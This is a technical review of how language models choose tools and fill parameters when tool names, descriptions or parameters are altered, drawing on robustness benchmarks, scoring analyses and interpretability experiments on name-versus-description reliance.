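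These tests measure which tool a model picks, not the values it gives the tool's parameters. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied those values in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*. They collected 600 tool-use runs for each of four models, altered the documentation, ran the models again and compared the new calls with the original ones. One alteration swapped the descriptions of two parameters but not their names. A model that relies on descriptions should then swap the two values, while a model that relies on names should make the same call as before.

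The table shows the percentage of cases in which the values differed from what the task required. Reordering the parameters is a useful comparison because it does not change their meaning.

| Model | Parameters reordered | Two descriptions swapped | Wrong types declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.7 | 21.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0 | 19.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 9.8 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
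| ToolLLaMA v2 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 37.8 |

Swapping two parameters' descriptions did no more damage than reordering, so the models probably relied on parameter names to decide where each value went. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the test swapped only one pair and some calls may not have used either parameter. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier.

The declared type did affect the values the models passed. When it was wrong, 20.5% to 24.0% of cases had values that violated the tool's specification, compared with at most 4.5% for any other change to the documentation. Calls were graded against the original call, so a model that followed the false type counted as failing. A correct type should therefore help with the `"10s"` version of `timeout`, but it can't show whether a value is in seconds or milliseconds.

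### RoTBench's parameter scores, given the right tool

RoTBench gives a call no credit for its parameters if the tool is wrong, so its parameter scores mix two kinds of error. Dividing the parameter-identification score by the tool-selection score separates them. On Clean, GPT-4 chose the right tool in 84 of 105 cases and also filled the right set of parameters in 55 of those, which gives 52.38 / 80.00, or 65%. The same division on the scores that Ye and colleagues report gives these percentages:

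| | Clean | Slight | Medium | Heavy | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65 | 57 | 64 | 55 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 48 | 64 | 43 | 52 |
| NexusRaven v2 | 77 | 74 | 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Students | 100 | 97 | 94 | 93 | 97 |

Even without noise, GPT-4 got the parameters wrong in a third of the calls that named the right tool, while the students made no such errors. This gap is larger than any drop the noise caused. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it requires exactly the expected set of parameters, so a model that fills in an extra optional one scores zero.

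At the Slight level, the two GPT models lost points by correcting misspelled parameter names, just as they did with tool names. Ye and colleagues attribute 33.85% of GPT-3.5-turbo's parameter errors to such corrections, which works out to 22 of the 65 calls with the right tool but the wrong parameters. If those 22 had counted as right, its rate would have been 65% instead of 48%, slightly above its rate on Clean. For GPT-4, the share is 22.83%, or about 16 of 69 errors, and its rate would have risen from 57% to about 67%. Corrections could explain the whole loss for both models. The reversed and random parameter names at the Medium level barely lowered their rates.

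The division has its own bias, because it compares different requests at each level. When noise makes tools harder to identify, the difficult requests drop out, and the remaining calls may have easier parameters. This could be why GPT-4 did slightly better on Union than on Clean, although every Union case has noise in the parameters. The difference could also be chance, since GPT-4 chose the right tool in only 61 Union cases, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

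The percentages also understate the effect of parameter noise at Slight, Medium and Heavy, where half the cases leave the parameters alone. A rough correction is possible for GPT-4 at Heavy:

- It chose the right tool in 126 cases. By the earlier estimate for swapped names, about 84 of these had altered parameters and 42 had swapped tool names.
- If it handled the 42 cases with normal parameters as well as on Clean, it got about 28 of them right.
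- It got 69 right in total, which leaves about 41 of the 84 cases with altered parameters, or 49%.

On this estimate, the altered parameters lowered GPT-4's rate by about 16 points, from 65% to 49%. But some of them were new mandatory parameters, and a model that omits one has missed an instruction rather than been misled by a name. By design, the right tool gains a new parameter in at least a quarter of the cases with altered parameters. If GPT-4 had always omitted it and otherwise done as well as on Clean, its rate would have been 49% or a little lower. Omissions alone could therefore explain the whole loss, but we can't tell from the published scores whether they did.

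Shuffling parameter names, the other change at this level, hardly affects parameter identification, because a call that fills `location` and `units` has the right set of names even if their values are swapped. Swapped values lower only the content-filling score. Dividing that score by the parameter-identification score shows no drop for GPT-4. When it had the right parameters, it also had the right values 77% of the time at Heavy and 76% on Clean. This comparison could easily miss a real effect, since the right tool's parameter names are shuffled in only about an eighth of Heavy cases.

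### Fields renamed after release

Developers sometimes rename a parameter in a tool that applications already use. Stripe, a payments company, renamed its setting for settlement timing in a July 2025 update. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) use "interface drift" to mean changes to a tool's text that don't change what the tool does. They mainly wanted to test SchemaShield-Lite, a method for repairing faulty calls, but they first measured how much harm the changes did.

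Renaming a parameter is riskier when the developer forgets to update the examples in the description. Suppose the weather tool's `location` parameter is renamed to `place`, but the description still contains the example `location: "Lima, Peru"`. A model that copies the example fills in a parameter that no longer exists.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the model reads a conversation between several people and writes the call they need. They made three kinds of change:

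- They added examples with old field names to the descriptions, or promotional wording.
- They renamed or reordered the parameters.
- They added a distractor, a second tool whose description overlapped with the first.

The table gives accuracy in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

| Change | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 76.0 | 74.7 | 1.3 |
| Parameters only | 76.7 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
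| Distractor only | 75.7 | 71.0 | 4.7 |
| All three | 76.3 | 71.3 | 5.0 |

The "Before" scores come from separate runs on the same unchanged tools, and they differ by up to one point, or three tasks. The score fell by two tasks with the renamed parameters and by four with the altered descriptions, so neither result is clear evidence of harm. All three changes together lowered the score by only one task more than the distractor alone, so even combining a renamed field with an example that uses an old name seems to have done little damage.

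These renames were probably easy to handle because the new names still described the values. When Wu and colleagues used names such as `p1` and `p2`, all three small models they tested followed the schema less often, though the calls were to tools that didn't suit the request.

The distractor did the most harm at least partly because every DICE-BENCH task in this test began with a single tool, so adding the distractor was the only change that gave the model another tool to choose. The experiment therefore can't show whether an old example or a renamed parameter makes a model choose the wrong tool, as renaming did in some of the tests by Li and colleagues.

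The model rarely made a complete and valid call to the distractor, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the problem as confusion between tools. With all three changes, it failed 22 tasks it had solved before. In 20 of them, its call was invalid or incomplete, and in the other two a value didn't match the answer key. A missing tool name was a common fault. In an earlier run, 35 of the 300 calls had no usable name. The extra tool apparently made the model less likely to finish a call, rather than more likely to choose the wrong tool.

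Extra tools also cause errors when the list already has several. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) added related tools to the candidate lists for 200 BFCL requests, raising the average from 2.7 tools to 5.6. Nine models lost between 1 and 7.5 points. Depending on the model, 23% to 71% of the resulting failures were wrong parameter values, so similar tools can cause errors in the arguments as well as in the choice of tool.

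Some models cope with drift much better than others. In a harsher test on 200 BFCL tasks, with stronger edits and three distractors, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 tasks it had solved before, and the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed 38. Llama 4 Scout failed only 11, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.0%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't separate these losses by type of change, so renamed fields could have done more harm here than on DICE-BENCH.

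Their changes resemble real updates. Of the 11 entries they checked in the official changelogs of Stripe and the note-taking service Notion, six matched their edits to documentation or parameters, and three others added or merged neighbouring tools. This shows that such changes happen, but the sample is too small to show how often.

### Correct values marked wrong

A change in wording can also lower a score without making the call any worse. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor rephrased the same 200 requests without changing their meaning or the tools. In one request about humidity, "Miami,Florida" became "Miami,FL", and models then wrote "Miami, FL" as the location. The answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL", so the call counted as an error.

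The nine models lost between 7 and 17.5 points on the rephrased requests, and 70% to 90% of the errors were mismatched values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor conclude that most of the failures come from the scoring method rather than the models' sensitivity to wording. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell from 96.5% to 82.5%, which means 35 errors. If 70% to 90% of those were acceptable answers, its true accuracy was between about 95% and 98%, and there was little or no drop. But Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor don't report how many of the mismatched values were equivalent to the expected ones, and some were presumably wrong.

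The same problem can distort tests with renamed parameters. If a researcher renames a weather tool's `location` parameter to `city`, a model may write "Oslo" instead of "Oslo, Norway". The tool might accept either, but a scorer that requires the longer form would record an error and make the renaming look harmful.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues inspected 13 calls from three other models that their repair method had failed to fix. Eleven had mismatches of this kind, differing from the answer key only in format or wording, such as `regular_season` for "regular season". Strict matching can also create false improvements. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 74.0% with the original tools and 77.7% after the changes, but 15 of its 23 apparent gains came from formatting differences that had counted as errors the first time. Drops of about one point for renamed fields and old examples are too small to interpret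 when the scoring is this noisy.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning instead of exact text, and note that other researchers use a language model as a judge. These judges also make mistakes. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites an audit of BFCL's latest version in which the model judge and human evaluators disagreed 20% of the time.

Comparing meanings would also hide the `timeout` error. Both `10` and `"10s"` mean ten seconds, but a tool that requires the unit may reject `10`. A fairer scorer would need a separate rule for each parameter, allowing only the formats the tool accepts.

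## Paraphrased, vague and missing descriptions

Most of the experiments so far changed tool names and left the descriptions alone. Others keep the names and reword the descriptions, make them vaguer, make those of neighbouring tools sound alike, or delete part of the text. Because the names stay the same, a model can score well on these tests by picking tools by name alone.

### Paraphrases

For AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini reword the tool descriptions in one set of cases and the parameter descriptions in another. They told it to keep the meaning, the constraints and roughly the same length. In one description, it changed "Retrieve a list of collectable items" to "Obtain a list of collectible items".

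The average loss of less than 5 points mentioned earlier also covers two changes to the user's request. Averaging each type separately over the 21 models gives a clearer picture:

| Change | Average drop (points) | Largest drop for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Paraphrased parameter descriptions | 0.7 | 5.0 |

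With paraphrased tool descriptions, ten models did slightly worse, eight did slightly better and three stayed the same. The largest drop, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, was a net loss of nine tasks out of 199, or about 4.5 points. The margin of error for each model's change is about 9 points either way, so these results don't show that paraphrasing did any harm.

The paraphrases also removed very little information. GPT-5.4 compared a sample of them with the originals and rated the tool descriptions 4.98 out of 5 on average and the parameter descriptions 4.72. A few parameter descriptions lost information. For example, "standard deviation" became "variance measure", which could lead a model to pass the square of the right value.

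A drop of 0.3 points could mean that the models understood the new wording, or that they never needed the descriptions. The task with the collectable items suggests the second explanation. The user asks about a gene mutation, and the only two tools are `mutation_type.find` and `get_collectables_in_season`, so the names are enough to choose the right one. The candidate lists average 4.4 tools, and in more than half of the tasks they average only about three.

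Descriptions matter more when the tool names don't make clear which tool to use. In a bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, a model asked to summarise a document chose `vector_doc`, a search tool, instead of `list_doc`, and the developers fixed this by editing the descriptions. The tenfold changes in usage mentioned earlier also came from edited descriptions, but there the competing tools could all do the same job. When a model has no other reason to prefer one tool, it may well be swayed by wording that would make no difference in the gene-mutation task.

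Another bug report shows that models do use parameter descriptions. The description of a time field gave "1h ago" as the default, and agents sent exactly that text, which the tool couldn't parse.

### Vaguer descriptions

Zheng and colleagues went further in ToolRobustBench by removing the phrases in a description that directly matched the request, while still stating the tool's general function. Under a rule like this, "Reports present temperature and sky conditions for one place" might become "Returns current information about a location".

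They made each change at three strengths. Light changes make one small alteration, medium ones increase the ambiguity, and heavy ones apply the strongest alteration available, sometimes with a second one. Before they tested any model on the changes, a program scored the strength of each, partly by how many words of the description survived and how similar the neighbouring tools had become. It rejected any set of changes whose strength didn't increase from light to medium to heavy.

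The seven models succeeded in 92.7% of cases with the vaguer descriptions, compared with 99.4% of the corresponding cases with nothing changed. The table also shows results for the benchmark's two other interface changes. Each change covers 1,008 cases.

| Change | Failures | Success (%) | Success at medium and heavy strength (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less readable names | 71 | 93.0 | about 90 |
| Vaguer descriptions | 74 | 92.7 | just under 90 |
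| More similar neighbouring tools | 102 | 89.9 | about 85 |

The last column is an estimate, worked out in the same way as the earlier one for opaque names.

This result is much more informative than the one for paraphrases. The names stayed readable, so a model that relied only on names would have done just as well as before. These models failed 74 times, compared with about six failures expected from their error rate on unchanged tools. So they were using the descriptions in at least some cases.

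Vague descriptions and opaque names did about equal harm, but the description may well matter more to the models than the name. A vague description still gives the tool's general purpose, while an internal-looking code removes almost everything a name conveys, so the vague descriptions did as much harm with less information lost. The strength scores can't confirm this because they rank name changes and description changes separately.

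### Blurred boundaries between tools

Making neighbouring tools more alike did the most harm. Zheng and colleagues did this by adding cues that suggested similarity, or by giving related tools nearly identical names and descriptions. This can change the names too, so the result isn't only about descriptions.

Such changes can make it hard to distinguish tools like the benchmark's route planner and travel-time estimator, which take the same parameters. If both descriptions said "provides travel information between two places", only the names would distinguish the tools, and if the names also became more alike, little would distinguish them.

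If too much information is removed, a request like this has no right answer. Zheng and colleagues had a human annotator check whether the answer could still be recovered in the part of the benchmark where information is missing from a tool's output, but they report no such check for the interface changes. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 134 of the 144 interface cases at heavy strength, so most of them still contained enough information to find the right tool.

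Developers run into the same problem. One of the bug reports that AgentRobustBench draws on concerns a database server with nine related tools whose descriptions were vague. The model kept picking the wrong tool until the developers added clauses to the descriptions stating when not to use each one.

### Missing descriptions

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark in which agents talk to a simulated user and change the state of a small world, includes a test that deletes tool descriptions. It removes only the one-line summary of what a tool does and keeps the tool's name, its parameter names and the documentation of its parameters and return value. The weather tool, for example, would lose its summary, but the documentation of its return value could still mention temperature.

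A second version removes the parameter documentation, and a third removes the declared types. In both, the agent can learn from its mistakes. For instance, if it passes a value of the wrong type, the error message gives the expected type. These versions test both whether an agent needs the documentation and whether it can recover from errors. Every version also adds three distracting tools, so the fair comparison is with a run that has the same three tools and intact documentation.

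Wu and colleagues tested models on 15 tools that had names and parameters but no descriptions, giving each model one request per tool. The eight models with at least 4 billion parameters chose the correct tool for 12 to 15 of the 15 requests, and four of them made no mistakes. Gemma 3 1B chose correctly for only eight.

In a separate run, they restored the descriptions and tested three of the models with the real names and with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14`. The parameters stayed the same throughout. Together, the two runs give these accuracies in per cent:

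| Model | Names and descriptions | Names only | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 93 | 80 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemma seems to need the names more and Qwen the descriptions, but the differences are small, since one request changes a score in the "Names only" column by about 7 points. Llama could manage with either names or descriptions alone. Deleting its descriptions made no difference, but it can use them, since they were enough when the names were gone.

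The tools were also unusually easy to tell apart. They came from eight different fields, and some requests contained the tool's name, as in "Calculate 15 * 37." for `calculate`. If several tools did similar jobs, deleting the descriptions would probably hurt performance much more.

### Separating understanding from indifference

Llama's results show why a small drop is ambiguous. To find out whether a model can use descriptions, a researcher has to take away the names as well. The simplest complete experiment has four conditions, which combine informative or meaningless names with informative or missing descriptions. With eight tools, perfect copying and parameters that give nothing away, the name reader and description reader described earlier would score as follows, next to a model that can use either source:

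| Model | Both informative | Names only | Descriptions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name reader | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Description reader | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Can use either | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

The first and third models can't be told apart by deleting descriptions while the names are intact, since both still score 100%. They differ only once the names are meaningless. Let *A* be accuracy in each condition. The value of the descriptions can then be measured twice:

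with informative names: *A*(both) − *A*(names only)

with meaningless names: *A*(descriptions only) − *A*(neither)

For a model that can use either source, the first difference is zero and the second is 87.5 points. For a model that uses only names, both differences are zero.

The second difference can't be calculated without the "neither" condition, which shows how much a model gets from parameters, list order and guessing. If a model scored 70% with neither source, it would be finding most tools in some other way, and a score of 80% with descriptions would mean they added only 10 points. Wu and colleagues report the other three conditions but not this one. Zheng and colleagues also leave it out. They combined some of their changes, such as vague descriptions with distracting requests, but not vague descriptions with opaque names.

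The same design can test paraphrases by comparing original descriptions with reworded ones, instead of informative descriptions with missing ones. Zhou and colleagues could repeat their test with every tool renamed `func_1`, `func_2` and so on. If the drop in accuracy from rewording stayed near zero and accuracy stayed well above guessing, the models must have been able to use the new wording. If the drop grew, the real names had been masking the effect of rewording. If accuracy was close to guessing even with the original descriptions, the drop would be small because accuracy could hardly fall further.

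Such a test would need more than 199 tasks or a better method of comparison. If each drop has a margin of error of about 9 points, the difference between two drops has a margin of about 13. Running the same requests in all four conditions and comparing the results request by request would narrow that margin, because a hard request would lower the scores in every condition.

When a tool's name and description disagree, a model that can use either has to favour one. This never happens in the four conditions, but it does in the swapped-name cases that Ye and colleagues built for RoTBench. Repeating those cases with paraphrased descriptions would show whether less familiar wording makes a model more likely to rely on the name.

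### Whether the model calls a tool at all

The tests above mostly measure which tool a model chooses, but wording can also affect whether it calls one at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked open models questions that a program could answer, each worded in five ways. One question asked Qwen3-8B to count the atoms other than hydrogen in a molecule. With four of the wordings, the model called the right tool and answered correctly. With the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms in prose, reached its token limit and got the answer wrong.

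They also varied the text that introduces the tools to the model. The table shows how often three models called a tool for the molecule questions, averaged over the five wordings. The number in brackets is the gap in percentage points between the wordings with the most and fewest calls.

| Introduction to the tools | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 84% (43) | 50% (27) | 89% (22) |
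| Second version | 97% (7) | 94% (6) | 100% (0) |
| Third version | 88% (34) | 64% (30) | 98% (11) |

Phi-4 called a tool almost twice as often with the second version as with the first, although the tools were the same. This matters for accuracy because models that called a tool for these questions were right at least 97% of the time. Phi-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly with the first version, and 98% when the tool's result was already in the prompt.

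The wording of the request had even larger effects on some models. One of the five wordings asked for the answer alone, which a model could take as an instruction not to write a tool call first. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of cases with that wording and in at least 61% with each of the others. After Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the clause asking for the answer alone, the model called tools with every wording.

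These models wrote their calls as lines of plain text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three of them with their built-in structured calling format, all three called a tool for essentially every molecule question. In mathematics, where the tools only return intermediate results, Qwen3-8B's call rate ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the wording, even with this format.

If a benchmark gives zero for a missing call, a model that chose to answer by itself therefore gets the same score as one that misread the descriptions. This probably had little effect on the ToolRobustBench scores, because Zheng and colleagues found few missing calls.

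## Why models rely on names: evidence from code and from inside the network

Language models learn from text in which names are usually accurate. A function called `sort_list` almost always sorts a list, and its documentation describes sorting. A model that predicts the rest of the code from the name is therefore right most of the time. Ignoring the documentation does little harm to its predictions during training, because the name and the documentation usually match.

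People rely on names too. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) review studies in which descriptive names helped programmers find bugs faster, while misleading ones gave them a wrong first impression of the code. So a model can reasonably rely on names, but it makes a mistake when it keeps following one that the rest of the text contradicts.

Testing this explanation directly would require training a large model from scratch on text with unreliable names. Because that is expensive, researchers have instead changed the names in existing code or traced a name's influence through a trained network.

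### Code with misleading names

Shen and colleagues' method resembles renaming tools. They replaced the names in code with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or with names from unrelated code. Renaming doesn't change what the program does, so the right answers stay the same.

In one test, four models chose between two descriptions of a program. One was correct, and the other described the program that the misleading names came from. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

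| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Three of the models did just as well with placeholders, so they could understand the code without meaningful names. Yet with misleading names, they picked the wrong description in 21% to 27% of cases. The only wrong option was the description that fitted the misleading names. Copying errors can't explain these results, since the models never had to write a name.

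Misleading names also changed the code models wrote. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to finish a function that computes the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholders. When they named the function `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the existing line computed a mean. Across all such tasks, the four models lost 11 to 29 points with misleading names. With placeholders, the changes ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 3.

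Function names seem to matter most. Shen and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen name in each piece of code, then compared one-sentence summaries of the code with a reference description. The summaries scored 16.8 out of 100 for overlap when the replaced name was a function's, 18.5 when it was a parameter's and 19.0 when it was a local variable's. A function's name appears only about once in each piece of code and a parameter's about three times, so the number of altered words doesn't explain the order of the scores.

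This matches RoTBench's finding that noise in tool names did more harm than noise in parameters, but it is only an association. The three averages seem to come from different pieces of code. A function's name is also often a short summary of the function, so a model that repeats the words in the name will score well on overlap.

When Shen and colleagues put all the words and symbols of each program in random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries fell from 18.8 to 15.0 on the same measure. The summaries also scored 15.0 when the programs were left intact except for placeholder names. A one-sentence summary mostly needs the topic, and the names apparently supplied much of it.

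Names mattered far less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. Three models had to infer the type (such as text or a list) of each of 317 variables, and nearby lines made the type clear. Renaming the variables changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points in either direction, even when the new names suggested the wrong type. A clear description might similarly reduce the effect of a misleading tool name, though the type questions were easy and had only 15 possible answers.

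### Swapped Python functions in 2023

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with a harsher swap. In Python, the line `len, print = print, len` exchanges two built-in functions, so that `print` measures length and `len` displays text. The researchers put a line like this before each of 1,000 real functions and compared the probabilities that models gave to two versions of the function's code, one correct under the swap and one correct only without it.

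Every model gave the higher probability to the version that ignored the swap in every case. In two families, OPT and GPT-3, the larger models preferred it more strongly. That makes sense if larger models predict ordinary code better but don't account for the swap. Chat models instead had to pick one of the two versions. Two Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in less than 4%.

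These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test is also harder than a swap of tool names, because `len` has had the same meaning in an enormous amount of code, while a weather tool may have any of a dozen names. Still, Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed early on that a model can follow the usual meaning of a name even when the correct definition is in its prompt.

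### A model that chooses without writing

None of these experiments shows where in the network a name takes effect. That is easier to find out in a typed decision model, which chooses among options and writes no text. The user supplies a text, a question and a set of named options with definitions, and the model returns a probability for each option (*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, 2026). The task resembles choosing a tool from a list.

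These models can rely heavily on names. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the names of two options without changing their definitions. For example, the option defined as "A human should inspect this run" would be renamed from "yes" to "no". Swapping "yes" and "no" made a model called Laya choose a different definition in 76.9% of 1,200 questions, while swapping "0" and "1" changed only 6.5% of its choices. For Jev, a closed model, the figures were 32.5% and 2.1%.

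With random five-character names, accuracy on these two-option questions stayed within 3.3 points of its level with neutral names. A typed decision model never has to reproduce a name, so this fits the earlier suspicion that random tool names hurt small generative models partly because they are hard to copy. Random names can still harm a model's choice, though. On questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%.

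Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, examined the internal workings of Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder (a network that processes the whole input at once). They used 951 questions about short texts, with four sets of options: company departments, topics, types of hardware failure and sentiments. To make the names conflict with the descriptions, they moved each name to the next option's description. They tested the released model and a version they had trained further on 2,818 examples of the same kinds of question.

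| Version | Original names | Letters as names | No descriptions | Swapped: picks by description | Swapped: picks by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 29.8 | 52.7 |
| Trained further | 86.4 | 85.3 | 83.8 | 33.1 | 58.8 |

The released model followed the name in 52.7% of the questions. In 17.5%, it picked an option whose name and description both failed to fit. Each set has at least three options, so if the model's guesses were spread evenly across them, guessing accounts for at most 17.5 percentage points of the 52.7%.

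Both versions behaved like the model described earlier that can use either names or descriptions. They did almost as well without descriptions, or with letters in place of real names. Their preference for names shows only when the two conflict. The topic descriptions repeat the topic names, which makes the result with letters look somewhat better than it should.

Further training raised accuracy by about 17 points but didn't make the model favour descriptions. The names and descriptions in the training examples always agreed, so a model could learn the task from either. Three repeats of the training gave name-following rates between 47.8% and 55.8%, close to the released model's. This is the best evidence here that training data explains why models rely on names, though it comes from a small amount of extra training, not the original training of a large model.

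### Blocking the path from a name to the score

Laya puts a special token, called a marker, in front of each option. It computes the option's score from the marker's final state, so a name can affect the score only if information about it reaches a marker. To find the route, Khan and colleagues blocked it in different places:

1. Each token in the input has an internal state, a long list of numbers. The network updates these states in 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27.
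2. In every layer, a token collects information from other tokens through attention. The network computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for how much token *i* should take from token *j*, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ).
3. To block one connection, the researchers set its score to minus infinity. Its weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1.
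4. They did this for every connection from a marker to the tokens of its own option's name, in four neighbouring layers at a time. The rest of the network ran as usual.
5. They then counted how often the model still followed a swapped name, and checked its accuracy with the original names.

They used a sample of 320 questions, 80 for each set of options. The further-trained version followed names in 66.9% of these, a higher share than in the full set of 951. This is because the sample gives more weight to sentiment questions, where the model followed the names "positive", "negative" and "neutral" in 93.7% of the conflicts. The table shows the effect of each blockage, in per cent.

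| What the markers couldn't read | Name-following rate | Accuracy, original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| Their names, layers 14–17 | 16.2 | 90.0 |
| Their names, all layers | 3.8 | 90.6 |
| Their descriptions, layers 14–17 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| The question, layers 14–17 | 66.6 | 90.9 |
| The other options, layers 14–17 | 66.9 | 90.3 |
| The text to classify, layers 14–17 | 67.5 | 90.3 |

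Blocking the names in four middle layers removed about three quarters of the name-following. Blocking other connections in the same layers had no effect, so the drop wasn't just a result of disturbing the network. Earlier layers mattered little, since blocking the names in any window within layers 0 to 7 lowered the rate of name-following by at most 0.6 points.

Accuracy with the original names held up because the descriptions were enough on their own. Without descriptions, the same blockage cut accuracy on the full set of questions from 83.8% to 61.5%. Extending it to all layers cut accuracy to 12.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. These connections had been carrying useful information to the model and caused problems only when a name was wrong.

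Blocking the descriptions instead raised name-following to 86.2%. The markers therefore take in information from both names and descriptions in the same layers, and when the two conflict, the stronger signal usually determines the model's choice. In a version trained with randomised names, the markers still took in information from the names, but the model usually followed the descriptions.

The markers didn't need a direct connection to the text they were classifying. Accuracy stayed at 90.3% even with the connections between them blocked in all 28 layers, probably because the words in the names and descriptions already carried information from the text. By layer 14, the tokens of the name "billing" may hold information about how well billing fits the customer's message, so the marker needs a connection only to those tokens.

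Another method points to the same layers. Khan and colleagues ran each question with the original names and again with the swapped names, then copied the markers' states from the original run into the swapped one. Before layer 13, this repaired less than 5% of the damage. At layer 16, it repaired 90% for departments and topics, and 70% for hardware failures and sentiments. Copying the states of the name tokens instead repaired most of the damage up to layer 15 but none by layer 24, because the information had moved to the markers by then.

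No single component was responsible for the model's reliance on names. Each layer has 16 attention heads, and disabling the most influential head lowered name-following by only 8.8 points. How strongly a head attended to names didn't predict how much disabling it reduced name-following, so an attention map would have been misleading about which heads mattered.

### Limits of the Laya experiment

The 16.2% figure is for the version that Khan and colleagues trained further. In the released model, the same blockage lowered the rate from 54.1% to 28.1%. Blocking the names in all layers lowered it to 10.9%, so the released model seems to use names over a wider range of layers.

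All the evidence comes from one architecture and synthetic data. A language model wrote the texts and checked its own labels, though a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of them. The inputs averaged 101 tokens, far fewer than a list of real tool schemas would need. Laya also generates no tool calls, so the experiment can't show how a name affects the call a model writes.

Before running the tests, Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 scorable predictions, nine of which failed. They expected the model to read names in the first third of the network and ten heads to account for at least half of the effect. Instead, the model read names in the middle of the network, and the top ten heads accounted for 29% of the effect. The account of how the model works therefore came after the results and needs a test on another model, though the failed predictions don't cast doubt on the measured effect of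 the blockage.

### Tool vectors in generative models

Wu and colleagues looked inside models that write tool calls. They wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, stopping where the tool's name belongs, and recorded the hidden state there, which is the list of numbers that the network holds at the last token of the prompt. They then averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for the same tool to get a *tool vector*.

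A tool vector can serve to read the model's choice or to change it. To read the choice for a new request, the researchers found the tool vector most similar to its hidden state. To switch a model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added part of the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state **h**:

**h** ← **h** + 0.7 × (**v**_b − **v**_a)

Steering uses a vector inside the network to push a model from one tool towards another. When Gemma 3 4B was asked "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and steered from the weather tool towards the search tool, it called `search` with the query "weather in Tokyo". Across eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the intended tool name for 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools. Without steering, the models wrote that name in at most 1% of cases. Random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs.

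Reading the tool choice from the hidden state worked less well. On requests from BFCL, the nearest tool vector identified the right tool in 53% to 74% of cases, while the three models themselves called the right tool in 90% to 95%. A small text encoder given the request without the tool list reached 81%, so the hidden state might just reflect what the request is about.

To check whether the hidden state depends on the available tools as well as the request, Wu and colleagues removed the right tool from the list and kept the request the same. One of three models then named another listed tool in 35 cases. The hidden state recorded after the removal predicted that tool in 22 of them, and the one recorded before the removal in only 7. So the hidden state depends on both the tools and the request.

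### Choosing a tool and starting to write its name

Near the end of the network, the hidden state largely determines the next token, so steering there could work simply by making the first token of the target's name more probable. To test this, Wu and colleagues removed from the steering vector everything that directly raised or lowered the probability of any tool name's first token, then rescaled the remainder to the vector's original length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs still switched.

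| Model | Middle layer, full vector | Middle layer, name part removed | Last layer, full vector | Last layer, name part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

Steering in the last layer worked almost entirely through the names' first tokens, while steering in the middle layers worked nearly as well without the part tied to those tokens. These models therefore seem to choose a tool, at least partly, before they prepare to write its name, which supports treating a wrong choice and a miscopied name as different errors.

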